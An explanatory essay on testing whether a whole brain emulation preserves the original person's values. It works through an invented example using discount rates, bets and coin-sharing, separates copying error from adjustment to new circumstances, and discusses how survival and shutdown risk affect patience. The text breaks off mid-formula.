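# When a brain emulation chooses differently from the original person: adjustment to a new existence or copying error

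## What is tested when someone asks whether a brain emulation kept a person's values?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces both its internal processes and the behaviour they produce. Making one is often called "uploading". A successful emulation of a human being would remember that person's childhood, talk the way they talked and make the decisions they would have made. The original is the biological person whose brain was emulated. No human emulation exists, so evidence about how one would behave has to come mostly from models of small animal brains and studies of how living people choose.

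Anyone considering having their brain scanned and emulated would want to know whether the emulation would still care about the same things. So would a family or court that had to deal with it afterwards. Nobody knows how to read values off a brain scan, so testers would compare choices instead. They would ask the original person to make a set of decisions before the scan, then later ask the emulation to make the same decisions.

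If an emulation answers differently from the original person, the copy may be faulty. Or the copy may be accurate, and the person may be responding to a life that has changed a great deal, with a new body, a new life expectancy and perhaps other emulations made from the same scan. The answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, partly because of how an emulation would be made.

### From a brain to a running model

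In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) say the most foreseeable route to an emulation begins with imaging a preserved brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

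To turn a connectome into a working model, programmers give each neuron equations for how it adds up incoming signals and when it fires, and each synapse a strength. The connectome supplies only some of the numbers they need. The neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it records how many synapses join two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delays, or the cells' electrical properties. Modellers take some of the missing values from earlier experiments, fit others and guess the rest. They then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that sights and sounds can reach it and its output can become speech or movement.

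Scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, says the mapping can only happen after death. Functional magnetic resonance imaging leaves the brain intact but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. With the methods now in view, testers could not question the original person and the emulation side by side, because the original would be dead. They would have no baseline answer to any question that wasn't asked before the scan.

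Recordings of the living brain would be of limited use in checking a human emulation. In worms and fish, researchers can check a model against the activity of a large share of the animal's neurons. In people, surgeons using the densest probes have recorded about 100 neurons at once from a single insertion, Zanichelli and colleagues report, out of some 86 billion in the brain. Recordings on that scale would leave nearly all of the brain unchecked, so much of the evidence that an emulation is accurate would have to come from its behaviour.

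### Why matching behaviour is not enough

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulations from emulations, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain when it receives the same inputs from the same starting point, but it may work differently inside. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies.

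Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it, so the language model learns the pattern of the text and has to make up the rest.

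A program trained on a few hundred of a person's past decisions might also pass a test of similar decisions but choose differently from the person in an unfamiliar situation. Having the right kind of inner workings doesn't guarantee an accurate copy either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match the biological brain, as a separate quantity, so a model can meet their definition of an emulation and still be inaccurate.

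### The state of the field in late 2026

All of this is a long way from human use. The most complete work is on very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and models of its nervous system in a simulated body now reproduce simple behaviours such as its zigzag crawl. The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished map. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *A connectomics milestone*. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it was the largest brain map by neuron count at the time.

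In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model of the whole fly brain. It covers more than 127,000 neurons, gives them all the same basic properties and has one adjustable number, the overall strength of the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, put its accuracy at 91% across 164 experimental predictions, chiefly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such a crude model, but its neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signalling that adjusts how a brain responds from moment to moment. Whether anyone has "uploaded" a fly is disputed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported one company's claim, but Mineault flatly denies that it has happened.

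Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains at the level of synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. One team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of some 14,000 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team had to estimate the connections from brain imaging, because no synapse-level map of a whole human brain exists. Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility studies.

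Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging that it will collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The model may be useful, but by the distinction above it would be a simulation, because it would learn patterns of activity from many people without rebuilding the wiring of any one of them.

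The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and larval zebrafish brains in three to eight years and of a human brain in perhaps a few decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also gives a timescale of decades. Both forecasts come from people close to the work and are best read as informed guesses.

### Fidelity, and why a perfect copy might fail the test

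Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will one day succeed and propose judging the result by its fidelity, the degree to which the emulation's characteristics correspond with those of the real person. Testers would give both the same battery of standardised tests and compare the two profiles of scores. A faithful emulation should match the original's low scores as well as the high ones, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

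Linssen and Koene's battery of tests ranges from the firing patterns of neurons to mazes, memory for letter sequences, language, planning and the recall of particular personal memories. Most of these tests measure skills, and the battery covers values only marginally. Linssen and Koene also concede that nobody knows which tests are strictly necessary or what score should count as good enough, and they consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for fidelity.

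A test covers only a few of the situations in which a person's values guide their conduct. If an emulation matched every baseline score but then walked away from a sick friend whom the original would have nursed, most people who knew the original would doubt that the emulation had kept that person's values. Fidelity in the full sense therefore has to include how the original would have behaved in untested situations, even though test scores are the only part of it that anyone can measure directly.

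Linssen and Koene expect major changes in test results simply because uploading is such a radical change in a person's existence. Someone's personality, needs, desires and goals could all shift when they leave a biological body behind. A difference in scores would then mix the effects of the copying with the effects of the new life, which is a bigger problem for their measure than they acknowledge. They think personality tests are especially vulnerable to this, so they suggest a first round of testing straight after the upload.

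They cite no data for this, and none can exist until there is an uploaded person to observe. The expectation is still reasonable. If it is right, a flawless copy would drift from its baseline and could score badly on a test that measures fidelity by how closely the two profiles match. A poor match is therefore weak evidence of a poor copy until someone has worked out how far, and in which direction, the new circumstances would have changed the original person's profile.

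### Three tests of what a person wants

The usual test batteries focus mainly on skills, so checking whether an emulation kept a person's values requires separate tests. Three simple tests can cover many of those values because they concern time, risk and other people.

One test is a choice between money now and money later. The tester offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum in a year and varies the larger sum until the person finds the two equally good. This gives the person's discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down a delayed benefit. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year has a discount rate of 20%.

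Another test offers the person a bet with a known chance of winning one amount and losing another, which they can accept or turn down. Turning down a bet that would make money on average suggests that the possible loss matters more to them than the possible gain.

In the remaining test, the person receives ten coins and decides how many to give to somebody else, who has no say. The tester can vary the recipient to see whether the person's generosity depends on who receives the coins.

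A person's scores on such questions will vary a little between sessions even without a scan, so a difference of that size between original and emulation is not evidence that the person's values changed. Linssen and Koene ask testers to check any test for reliability, which is how consistent its results are regardless of when it takes place or who runs it. They also point out that people can answer carelessly, defensively or even randomly. It is sensible to run each test several times before the scan to see how much the original's answers vary. The gamble needs particular care, because a person who was close to undecided can change a yes-or-no answer for a very slight reason.

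### Ana before and after

Ana, an invented woman of 45, takes these tests before her scan. She discounts a one-year delay at 30%, so 130 in a year is worth the same to her as 100 today. She refuses an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, although the bet would gain her 50 on average. When she divides ten coins with a stranger, she gives away three.

Her emulation then takes the same tests. The testers have also made a second emulation from the same scan, and they add a new question about it. Here, a "copy" means any of several emulations that come from one scan or branch off from one another.

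| Test | Ana before the scan | Ana's emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for a one-year delay | 30% | 15% |
| Even chance of winning 200 or losing 100 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Coins given to a stranger, out of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Coins given to a copy, out of 10 | No baseline | 6 |

Suppose Ana took each test often enough for the testers to rule out ordinary variation between sessions, so the differences are real. The change in her discount rate is then larger than it may look. If Ana and her emulation each applied a constant yearly rate, a payment of 1,000 due in ten years would have a present value of about 73 for Ana and about 247 for her emulation.

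Ana's generosity to strangers has not changed. The six coins for a copy are harder to interpret, because she had no copies when she took the baseline tests. The testers could have asked her to imagine one, but they would have learned only what she expected to do.

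## When does a different choice show a different value?

Ana refused the bet and her emulation accepted it. A simple model of choice shows how her choice could have changed without any change in her values, even though she now seems to mind losing money less.

### What goes into a choice

Decision theorists usually assume that a person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability the person gives it, then add up the results:

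EU(option) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome, bodily state)

The formula includes bodily state because a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. A man who wants dinner at seven and turns it down at nine has the same utility function at both times, because that function sets how much a meal is worth to him at each level of hunger. Bodily states also affect choices that have nothing to do with food. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which hunger and arousal changed how impatient people were and how they judged risks.

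A choice therefore depends on a person's options, beliefs, bodily state and utility function. In this model, the utility function represents the person's values.

Suppose Ana has 100 to spare after paying for rent, food and medicine, and her utility is the square root of the money she has to spare. She is offered a bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Refusing leaves her with 100 and a utility of 10. Accepting would leave her with either 300 or nothing, for an expected utility of about 8.7, so she refuses. Her emulation has lower living costs and 400 to spare. If it refuses the same bet, its utility is 20. If it accepts, it ends up with either 600 or 300, for an expected utility of about 20.9, so it accepts. The emulation chooses differently from Ana even though it has the same utility function.

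A change in beliefs or in values could have produced the same answer. The utilities in this table are comparable only within a row.

| What changed | Money to spare | Believed chance of winning | Utility of money | Refusing | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Ana's baseline) | 100 | 50% | Square root | 10 | 8.7 |
| Circumstances | 400 | 50% | Square root | 20 | 20.9 |
| Beliefs | 100 | 60% | Square root | 10 | 10.4 |
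| Values | 100 | 50% | The amount itself | 100 | 150 |

### Why choices do not reveal their causes

Testers could look up how much money the emulation has, but its beliefs are harder to check. They can tell it that the chance of winning is even, but it may not trust them. Different combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to the same choices, so testers can't tell from a person's choices which combination that person has. Economists call this the identification problem.

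One way to find out what people believe is to watch how they bet. If a woman would rather bet on rain than on sunshine, she presumably thinks rain is more likely, provided that money is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. When the worth of money depends on what happens, economists speak of state-dependent utility.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through a well-known example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one version, he thinks the chances are even but would become more cautious with money if she died. Baccelli models this by setting the utility of money equal to the amount if she lives and to its square root if she dies.

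Mr Smith can win a prize of 100 by betting either on his wife's death, which he thinks has a 50% chance, or on another event, which he thinks has a 10% chance and which can happen only if she lives. He prefers to bet on the less likely event, because that bet has an expected utility of 10 and the bet on her death has an expected utility of 5. If the prize is only 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because the expected utility of that bet is now 1.5 and that of the other is 0.9. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but his choices suggest opposite conclusions about which event he thinks is more likely.

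Bets about an emulation's own future would pose the same difficulty. Suppose the company that runs it might go bankrupt, and the emulation would then lose access to most of what it spends money on, making money worth a quarter as much to it. If it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 50%, it will bet exactly like an emulation that puts the chance at 20% and expects money to be worth the same either way. Both would value a payment if the company survives four times as much as the same payment if it fails. More bets would not help, because a bet reveals only a probability multiplied by a utility. But testers would need to know the probability, since someone who expects to lose everything soon has a good reason to be impatient.

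*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives conditions under which a person's choices fit expected utility with state-dependent values, but more than one set of probabilities fits those choices equally well. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) builds on this work by adding a second kind of question, in which the person compares lotteries over combinations of events and prizes, such as an even chance of "the company survives and you have 100" or "the company fails and you have 300". These questions state the chances, so the answers depend on utilities alone. Testers can then use ordinary bets to work out the person's beliefs.

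Testers can't hold such a lottery, because they don't control whether the company fails. The person has to imagine it. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond real choices in this way. Ana's testers should therefore ask her hypothetical questions before the scan as well as offer her real bets, even though she may be wrong about how she would feel.

### Dividing the difference in two

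To say what part of a changed score comes from copying, write O for the original and E for the emulation, and "old" and "new" for the situations before and after the scan. O(old) is then Ana's baseline score and E(new) is her emulation's score. The difference between them has two parts:

E(new) − O(old) = [O(new) − O(old)] + [E(new) − O(new)]

The first bracket is the effect the new situation would have had on Ana herself. The second is the difference between what her emulation does and what she would have done in the same situation. Copying caused that difference, provided nobody has tampered with the emulation.

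The equation is true by arithmetic, since it adds O(new) once and subtracts it once. It is useful because the same raw difference can come from different combinations of the new situation and the copy. Ana's discount rate was 30% and her emulation's is 15%, a fall of 15 percentage points. If the new situation would have lowered Ana's own rate to 18%, it accounts for 12 of those points and the copy for 3. If it would have left her rate at 30%, the copy accounts for all 15. If it would have lowered her rate to 10%, the situation accounts for a fall of 20 points and the copy for a rise of 5.

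A copying error and an adjustment to new circumstances can also cancel out. Ana and her emulation both gave a stranger three coins. If the emulation's circumstances would have led Ana herself to give five, then a copying error lowered the gift by two coins, even though the two gifts match. A match with the baseline is good evidence of an accurate copy only if there is reason to think the new situation would not have changed the original person's score.

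There is no O(old) for the six coins that the emulation gave to another copy, so there is no total difference to divide. We can still ask what Ana would have given in the emulation's place, and that is the question that matters for judging the emulation.

The answer depends on O(new), which nobody can observe. The scan would leave no living Ana to test. Even if she survived a gentler scan, she would still have her old body and life expectancy. Testers could give her some features of the new situation, such as more money, but to put her fully into it they would have to emulate her, and then they would be measuring E again. A second emulation from the same scan would not help much, because it could share the errors of the first.

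O(new) is best understood as the score that a perfect, untampered copy of Ana would get after living through the same events as the real emulation. No one can know that a given copy is perfect, so O(new) has to be estimated from theory, experiments or people whose lives have changed in similar ways.

### Four causes of a changed choice

There are four ways in which Ana's emulation might have come to accept the bet.

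| Cause | Why the emulation accepts | Have its values changed? | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational response | It has more money to spare | No | O(new) − O(old) |
| Acquired value change | After a year among emulations that gamble for fun, it has come to enjoy risk | Yes | O(new) − O(old) |
| Fidelity loss | The modellers left out some of the signalling that made losses hurt | Probably, though other errors might only make it misjudge the odds | E(new) − O(new) |
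| Tampering | The company that runs it takes a share of every bet and has weakened its dislike of losing | Yes | E(new) − O(new) |

A small difference between E(new) and O(new) does not prove that Ana's values survived, because a perfect copy of her could acquire new values through experience, just as she could have. Whether such a change is legitimate is a separate question from whether the copy is accurate.

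In theory, a situational response is easy to distinguish from an acquired value change. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) separates derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental ones, which do not. Someone offered two lottery tickets has no reason to favour either. If they learn that the left-hand ticket has won, they will want it only because they already wanted to win, so their derived preference changes while their fundamental preference stays the same.

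Learning something can also change a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all desire for company after learning from a letter that someone they loved has died. The news gives them no reason to enjoy parties less, but it changes what they care about. Testers who find that an emulation has learned something upsetting therefore can't assume that its values are unchanged. They would need to ask whether its new choices follow from what Ana wanted before, given the news.

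A copying error can look like a change in values acquired through experience when the error affects how the emulation learns. Suppose Ana would have got over a bad experience in a month, but her emulation never does. The change began with a real event, but it lasts because of the copying error.

Tampering raises a similar problem, because an operator can change an emulation's values without editing the model. Kanwal and Tran point out that recommendation systems and chatbots already influence what people pay attention to and come to want. A company could influence an emulation in the same way by controlling what it sees and whom it meets. This influence would also have changed a perfect copy of Ana, so if testers counted it as part of the new situation, the change would appear in O(new) − O(old). Testers should exclude from that situation anything the operator did to change the emulation's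 values.

### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that economists should never explain behaviour by changes in taste. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When people start to behave differently, they say, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

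Stigler and Becker use "price" in a broad sense. In their theory, people produce the things they want, such as the enjoyment of music, from goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music learns to appreciate it, so each hour of listening yields more enjoyment. This lowers the price of enjoyment in this broad sense, and the listener consumes more of it. On this account, the listener has become more skilled at enjoying music, which an observer would describe as acquiring a taste for it.

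Stigler and Becker treat heroin addiction as the reverse case. Heroin produces euphoria, but past use means the user later needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If the amount of euphoria the user seeks hardly falls as this happens, they will take more and more heroin and get less euphoria from it, with no change in taste. Stigler and Becker explain advertising as a change in what buyers believe about a product, and fashion as the pursuit of social distinction through whatever currently provides it.

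Young people adapt to a permanent change in their surroundings more than old people do. Stigler and Becker say this is because the old have built up skills and knowledge suited to the old surroundings and have few years left to benefit from new ones. The more common explanation is that the young have more flexible tastes. If Stigler and Becker are right, an 80-year-old who became an emulation and expected to run for centuries should start to behave more like a young person. They might learn languages or drop old routines, and their family might think the copy had gone wrong, even though the change followed from the values they already had.

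This approach makes it harder to stop looking for an explanation too early. An investigator can say "her values have changed" or "the copy is faulty" about any surprising choice without much work. Stigler and Becker complain that changes in taste offer "endless degrees of freedom", meaning that an investigator can always invent a change to fit the facts.

But their full thesis is too strong for judging emulations. They claim that tastes are much the same in everybody. If that were true, an emulation of Ana that had a stranger's tastes would have lost almost nothing. They also hold that people with stable preferences do not discount the future merely because it is the future. If so, Ana's 30% could not reflect a taste, and a drop to 15% could not show that a taste had changed. To ask whether Ana kept her own values, we have to allow that she had some. The useful part of the thesis is the advice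 to look first for a change in circumstances.

### Explaining too much

The obvious objection is that somebody who looks for a change in circumstances will always find one. Suppose Ana used to visit her sister every week and her emulation stops going. The company that made the emulation has a product to defend, and could say that she stopped because a video call is less satisfying than a visit. If the emulation called her sister every day instead, the company could say that she did so because calls take no travel. Either way, the company can claim that her values are intact.

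According to Strohmaier and Messerli, the philosopher Richard Bradley argues against Stigler and Becker that the changes in belief an investigator must assume to keep tastes fixed can be just as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that keeping tastes fixed requires ever finer distinctions between options, until the investigator must attribute to the person beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of things.

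Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that if preferences are states of the brain, then anything that alters the brain enough can alter them. They mention heroin, brain damage and ordinary growing up, and it would be surprising if none of these changed people's fundamental preferences. The argument is even stronger for emulations, because copying errors alter the thing that realises the preferences. Assuming that fundamental preferences never change would rule out one of the main kinds of copying error before anyone had looked for it.

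### Models in which preferences change

Critics of Stigler and Becker have tried to show that changes in preference can also follow rules. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three ways of updating a person's preferences. In the simplest, only new information can change them. The second also allows changes in prior beliefs, and the third allows changes in fundamental desires too.

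In Bradley's third model, a change in one desire requires changes in others. Suppose Ana gives an evening of conversation a value of 5 and a silent evening −5, and cares about a dinner invitation only for the conversation. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of conversation at the dinner, the invitation is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 to her. If she comes to care less about talking and the two values shrink to 1 and −1, the invitation is worth only 0.6, although she has learned nothing new about the dinner. Other things she wanted for the sake of conversation should lose value as well. If an emulation still valued every party and phone call as highly as before, a loss of interest in conversation would be a doubtful explanation for a different choice.

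*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes each option by a list of features, only some of which matter to the person. Preferences can change when different features begin to matter, even if the person knows the same facts. An emulation might start judging holidays by how interesting they are and stop caring how restful they are. Its preferences would then shift consistently toward the more interesting ones.

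Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff use logic to model how a person can restore consistency after one preference changes. In Hansson's scheme, as Strohmaier and Messerli describe it, a person can gain or lose a preference, and an option can appear or disappear. Giving coins to a copy is a new option, so the six coins need not mean the emulation has lost any preference Ana had. Hansson also proposes that people should change no more of their other preferences than they need to.

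These models are partly advice about how a consistent person ought to change, so they do not reliably predict how a damaged brain would change. Strohmaier and Messerli admit that changes with a direct physical cause may fit the existing models less well. Still, the models imply that anyone who claims an emulation's values have changed should be able to say which value changed and which other choices ought to have changed with it.

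### Making the stable-tastes explanation testable

The claim that Ana's values are unchanged can be tested if somebody predicts the emulation's choices before it runs. They would estimate her utility function from her baseline choices, list the ways in which her circumstances will differ, and calculate how far each score should move and in which direction. Correctly predicting only the direction is weak evidence, because a discount rate can only rise, fall or stay the same, and a copying error might push it the same way as a longer life would. A forecast that the rate will fall from 30% to between 16% and 20% is a stronger test because it could easily be wrong. Ana's emulation, at 15%, would narrowly miss that range.

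A second bet can help test why the emulation accepted the first. If it accepted only because it has 400 to spare, and it still values money by its square root, it should refuse an even chance of winning 400 or losing 300. This bet has the same average gain of 50, but its expected utility is about 19.1, compared with 20 for refusing. If the emulation has stopped minding risk and now values money at face value, it should accept both bets. The second bet separates two explanations that the first could not, because the testers worked out beforehand what each implied. They should also use one utility function for all the money bets, rather than choose a new one whenever a result surprises them.

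Predictions of no change are just as important. Stigler and Becker accept that behaviour which stays the same while prices and incomes change might count against their theory. They explain much of it by habit, because working out a new decision takes time and effort. They may well be right, but an investigator who wants to use habit to explain why Ana's emulation still gives a stranger three coins should say so in advance and state how long the habit should last.

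The testers should also keep the wording of the questions and the form of the answers the same. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate, but not when they heard the equivalent death rate. People's preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. If Ana chose between two bets before the scan and her emulation priced each of them afterwards, the change of method could explain a difference in the results.

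If the emulation's choice differs from the prediction, the copy may be faulty, but the testers may also have got O(new) wrong, for example by overlooking a change in the emulation's circumstances or misjudging how much one mattered. They can revise the prediction, but they can't count the result that prompted the revision as evidence for it. They have to test the revised prediction against choices the emulation has not yet made.

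## How should a changed life expectancy alter choices about the future?

Any forecast of the emulation's discount rate has to account for the chance that the emulation will still exist when the payment arrives. Ana, who is 45, will grow old and die, while her emulation won't age but somebody could switch it off. Economists have a standard method for calculating how a change in survival odds should affect a person's choices, and its results are precise enough to compare with the fall from 30% to 15%.

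### Adding the risk of death to impatience

Economists still build on the model in Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. A future benefit is worth less than a present one for two reasons: people mark it down because it is late, and they may not live to enjoy it. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes out Yaari's model with a separate term for each reason. For a single benefit that arrives after t years, it comes to:

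value now = utility of the benefit × e^(−ρt) × chance of being alive after t years

A person's own discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which they discount the future for reasons other than the risk of death. The hazard rate, λ, is the yearly chance that a person dies or that an emulation ends for good. If λ is constant, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the person's own discount factor, e^(−ρt), gives e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so the effective discount rate is ρ + λ.

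These rates compound continuously rather than once a year. Ana's 30% annual rate is equivalent to a continuous rate of 26.2%.

The result holds only for benefits that are worthless to the person after death. If Ana would be glad for her sister to inherit the money, her death would not cancel its value, and she should add less than the full hazard rate. Testers who want to see the effect of mortality should offer something that only Ana can enjoy.

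Insurance can hide the effect too. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* considers a consumer who can buy annuities at fair prices. An annuity pays only while its buyer is alive. If the buyer has a 2% chance of dying within the year and interest is zero, a fair annuity that pays 100 to a survivor costs 98. The lower price exactly offsets the chance of dying before the payment, so the risk gives the buyer no reason to spend sooner. Someone who can buy such annuities might save as if they were sure to live, even though their effective discount rate includes the risk of death.

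### What a life table implies for Ana

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts an American's chance of dying between 45 and 46 at 0.28%. If the scan removed that risk and added no other, the sum in a year that the person values the same as 100 now would fall from 130 to 129.6. At 39 the risk is about 0.2%, and removing it would lower the equivalent sum from about 135.0 to 134.7 for someone with a continuous discount rate of 30% a year. Either change would be much smaller than the ordinary variation between test sessions.

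Mortality could explain the whole fall from 30% to 15% only if Ana had faced an 11.5% chance of dying within the year, a risk Americans face in their late eighties.

Mortality matters far more over longer delays. The table below uses Arias and colleagues' survival figures for a 45-year-old who is much more patient than Ana and whose own rate is 2%.

| Delay | Chance of living that long | Worth now of 100, with the risk of death | Worth now of 100, without it |
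|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.7% | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 10 years | 96.2% | 78.8 | 81.9 |
| 20 years | 88.3% | 59.2 | 67.0 |
| 40 years | 46.0% | 20.6 | 44.9 |

The risk of death between ages 45 and 85 averages about 1.9% a year, and rounding it to 2% barely changes the result. A payoff of 100 in forty years is worth about 20 today with that risk and about 45 without it. A project that pays off in forty years is therefore worth more than twice as much to someone who expects to be alive then.

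A money test would show little of this effect because Ana is so impatient. She discounts money at 30% a year, so 100 coins in forty years are worth about 0.003 of a coin to her now. Removing the risk of death also more than doubles that value, but it stays below a hundredth of a coin. A longer life would make a visible difference only to things she discounts at a much lower rate than money.

If a longer life expectancy explained the change in Ana's choices, her one-year discount rate should have hardly changed, and her interest in distant benefits should have grown. Her one-year rate halved, so the testers need another explanation.

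### Impatience that has little to do with dying

The same mismatch appears well beyond Ana's case. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals. They argue that much of the gap comes from how rewards change over time. Their rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and take it when the two rates become equal. Someone who sees only the decision can't tell whether the reward was growing slowly or the person was discounting steeply.

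Suppose Ana has no impatience and, as in the earlier example, values her spare money by its square root. She has 100 to spare this year and expects to have 169 next year. An extra coin is worth 1.3 times as much to her now as it will be next year, so she will ask for 30% more to wait a year for a small sum. Her emulation has 400 to spare and expects 529 next year, so by the same calculation it will ask for 15% more. The two discount rates differ as much as the measured ones did, although neither Ana nor her emulation discounts the future.

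Distrust could have the same effect. If Ana thought there was an 11.5% chance that the testers would never pay, and her emulation had no such doubt, her rate would fall from 30% to 15% while her patience stayed the same. Tannira and Bettencourt count losing the reward as a hazard alongside the person's death. In a one-year test, losing the reward may well be the larger hazard. Before the scan, testers should ask Ana what income she expects and how far she trusts them to pay, then ask the emulation the same questions.

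### Backups and shutdown

The calculations above removed Ana's risk of death without adding any new risks. A real emulation would run on machines that somebody has to power, repair and pay for. If a machine broke, the operator could restart the emulation from a backup, a stored file of its state. But a backup wouldn't help if the operator went bankrupt and stopped paying for storage, or deliberately deleted everything.

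Suppose the main machine and the backup each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.25%, slightly below Ana's own risk of death. If there is also a 3% chance that the company closes and deletes both, the total risk rises to about 3.2%, and more backups held by the same company could not bring it below 3%.

Nobody has data on how long emulations last, so we don't know whether an emulation's life expectancy would be longer or shorter than the original person's, or by how much. Life expectancy can also be a poor guide to the change because it doesn't show when the risk is highest. Arias and colleagues estimate that a 45-year-old will live another 36.5 years on average. An emulation with a constant risk of about 2.7% a year would have the same life expectancy. But Ana's risk is low now and will be high later, while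 the emulation's might be the same every year.

With a steady 1% chance of ending each year, the emulation could expect to run for a hundred years. It would still be more than three times as likely as Ana not to last long enough to receive a payment due next year. If nothing else had changed, it should be slightly less willing than Ana to wait one year for a reward. It should be more willing to wait forty years, because it would have a 67% chance of lasting that long and she had a 46% chance.

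A forecast of an emulation's choices should use the emulation's own estimate of its chances of survival. An operator might promise to run it forever, but the emulation might not believe the promise. Its estimate could be wrong even if the copy were accurate, though if it knew its odds of survival and ignored them, that would be reason to suspect a copying error.

### When nobody knows the risk

Ana can use a life table to look up her chance of dying. The first emulations would have no such table, and their uncertainty about that chance would affect how they discount outcomes at different delays.

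In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) argues that someone facing a known, constant hazard should discount exponentially, marking down each further year of delay by the same proportion. Someone who is unsure of the hazard should apply a lower rate to more distant years.

Suppose the emulation thinks its operator is equally likely to be sound, with a hazard rate of 1% a year, or shaky, with a rate of 20%. The expected hazard rate for the coming year is 10.5%. But shaky operators tend to fail early. If the emulation is still running after ten years, the chance that its operator is shaky has dropped from 50% to 13%, and the expected hazard rate is about 3.5%. After twenty years it is about 1.4%. So at the start, the emulation should discount a benefit steeply if it is delayed from this year to next year, but only slightly if it is delayed from year 20 to year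 21.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets out Sozou's derivation for a person whose beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving to time t is then 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 10% a year, the chance of surviving forty years is 20%, compared with about 2% if the hazard were known to be exactly 10%, because the true hazard might be very low. Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic, and many experiments have found that people and animals discount roughly this way.

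Fedus and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a stranger who offers someone $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today because they doubt the stranger's promise. If the same amounts are offered 365 and 366 days from now, many would wait the extra day, because a stranger who has kept the promise for 365 days will probably keep it for one more.

The emulation would also learn from its own survival. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to estimate a constant but unknown risk of termination. The estimated risk falls the longer the agent survives. An emulation could therefore become steadily more patient over ten uneventful years as it learned that its operator was reliable. Someone who didn't know its reasoning might mistake this for a change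 of character.

For ordinary humans the pattern is the opposite, because the risk of death rises with age through adult life. An emulation that moves from this known, rising risk to an unknown one should be less patient about the next few years than about the distant future. Ana's result is therefore even harder to explain by survival odds, since doubts about the operator should have raised her one-year rate.

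### Running speed

An emulation need not run at the speed of a biological brain. At ten times human speed, it would experience ten years in one calendar year. If it discounted benefits according to how much time it would experience before they arrived, a continuously compounded rate of 5% per experienced year would become 50% per calendar year. It would then want about 165 in a calendar year in place of 100 now, whereas at human speed it would have accepted about 105.

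Shutdown risk would usually follow the calendar, because companies fail and courts issue orders in calendar time. If the emulation runs at s times human speed, its effective rate per calendar year is:

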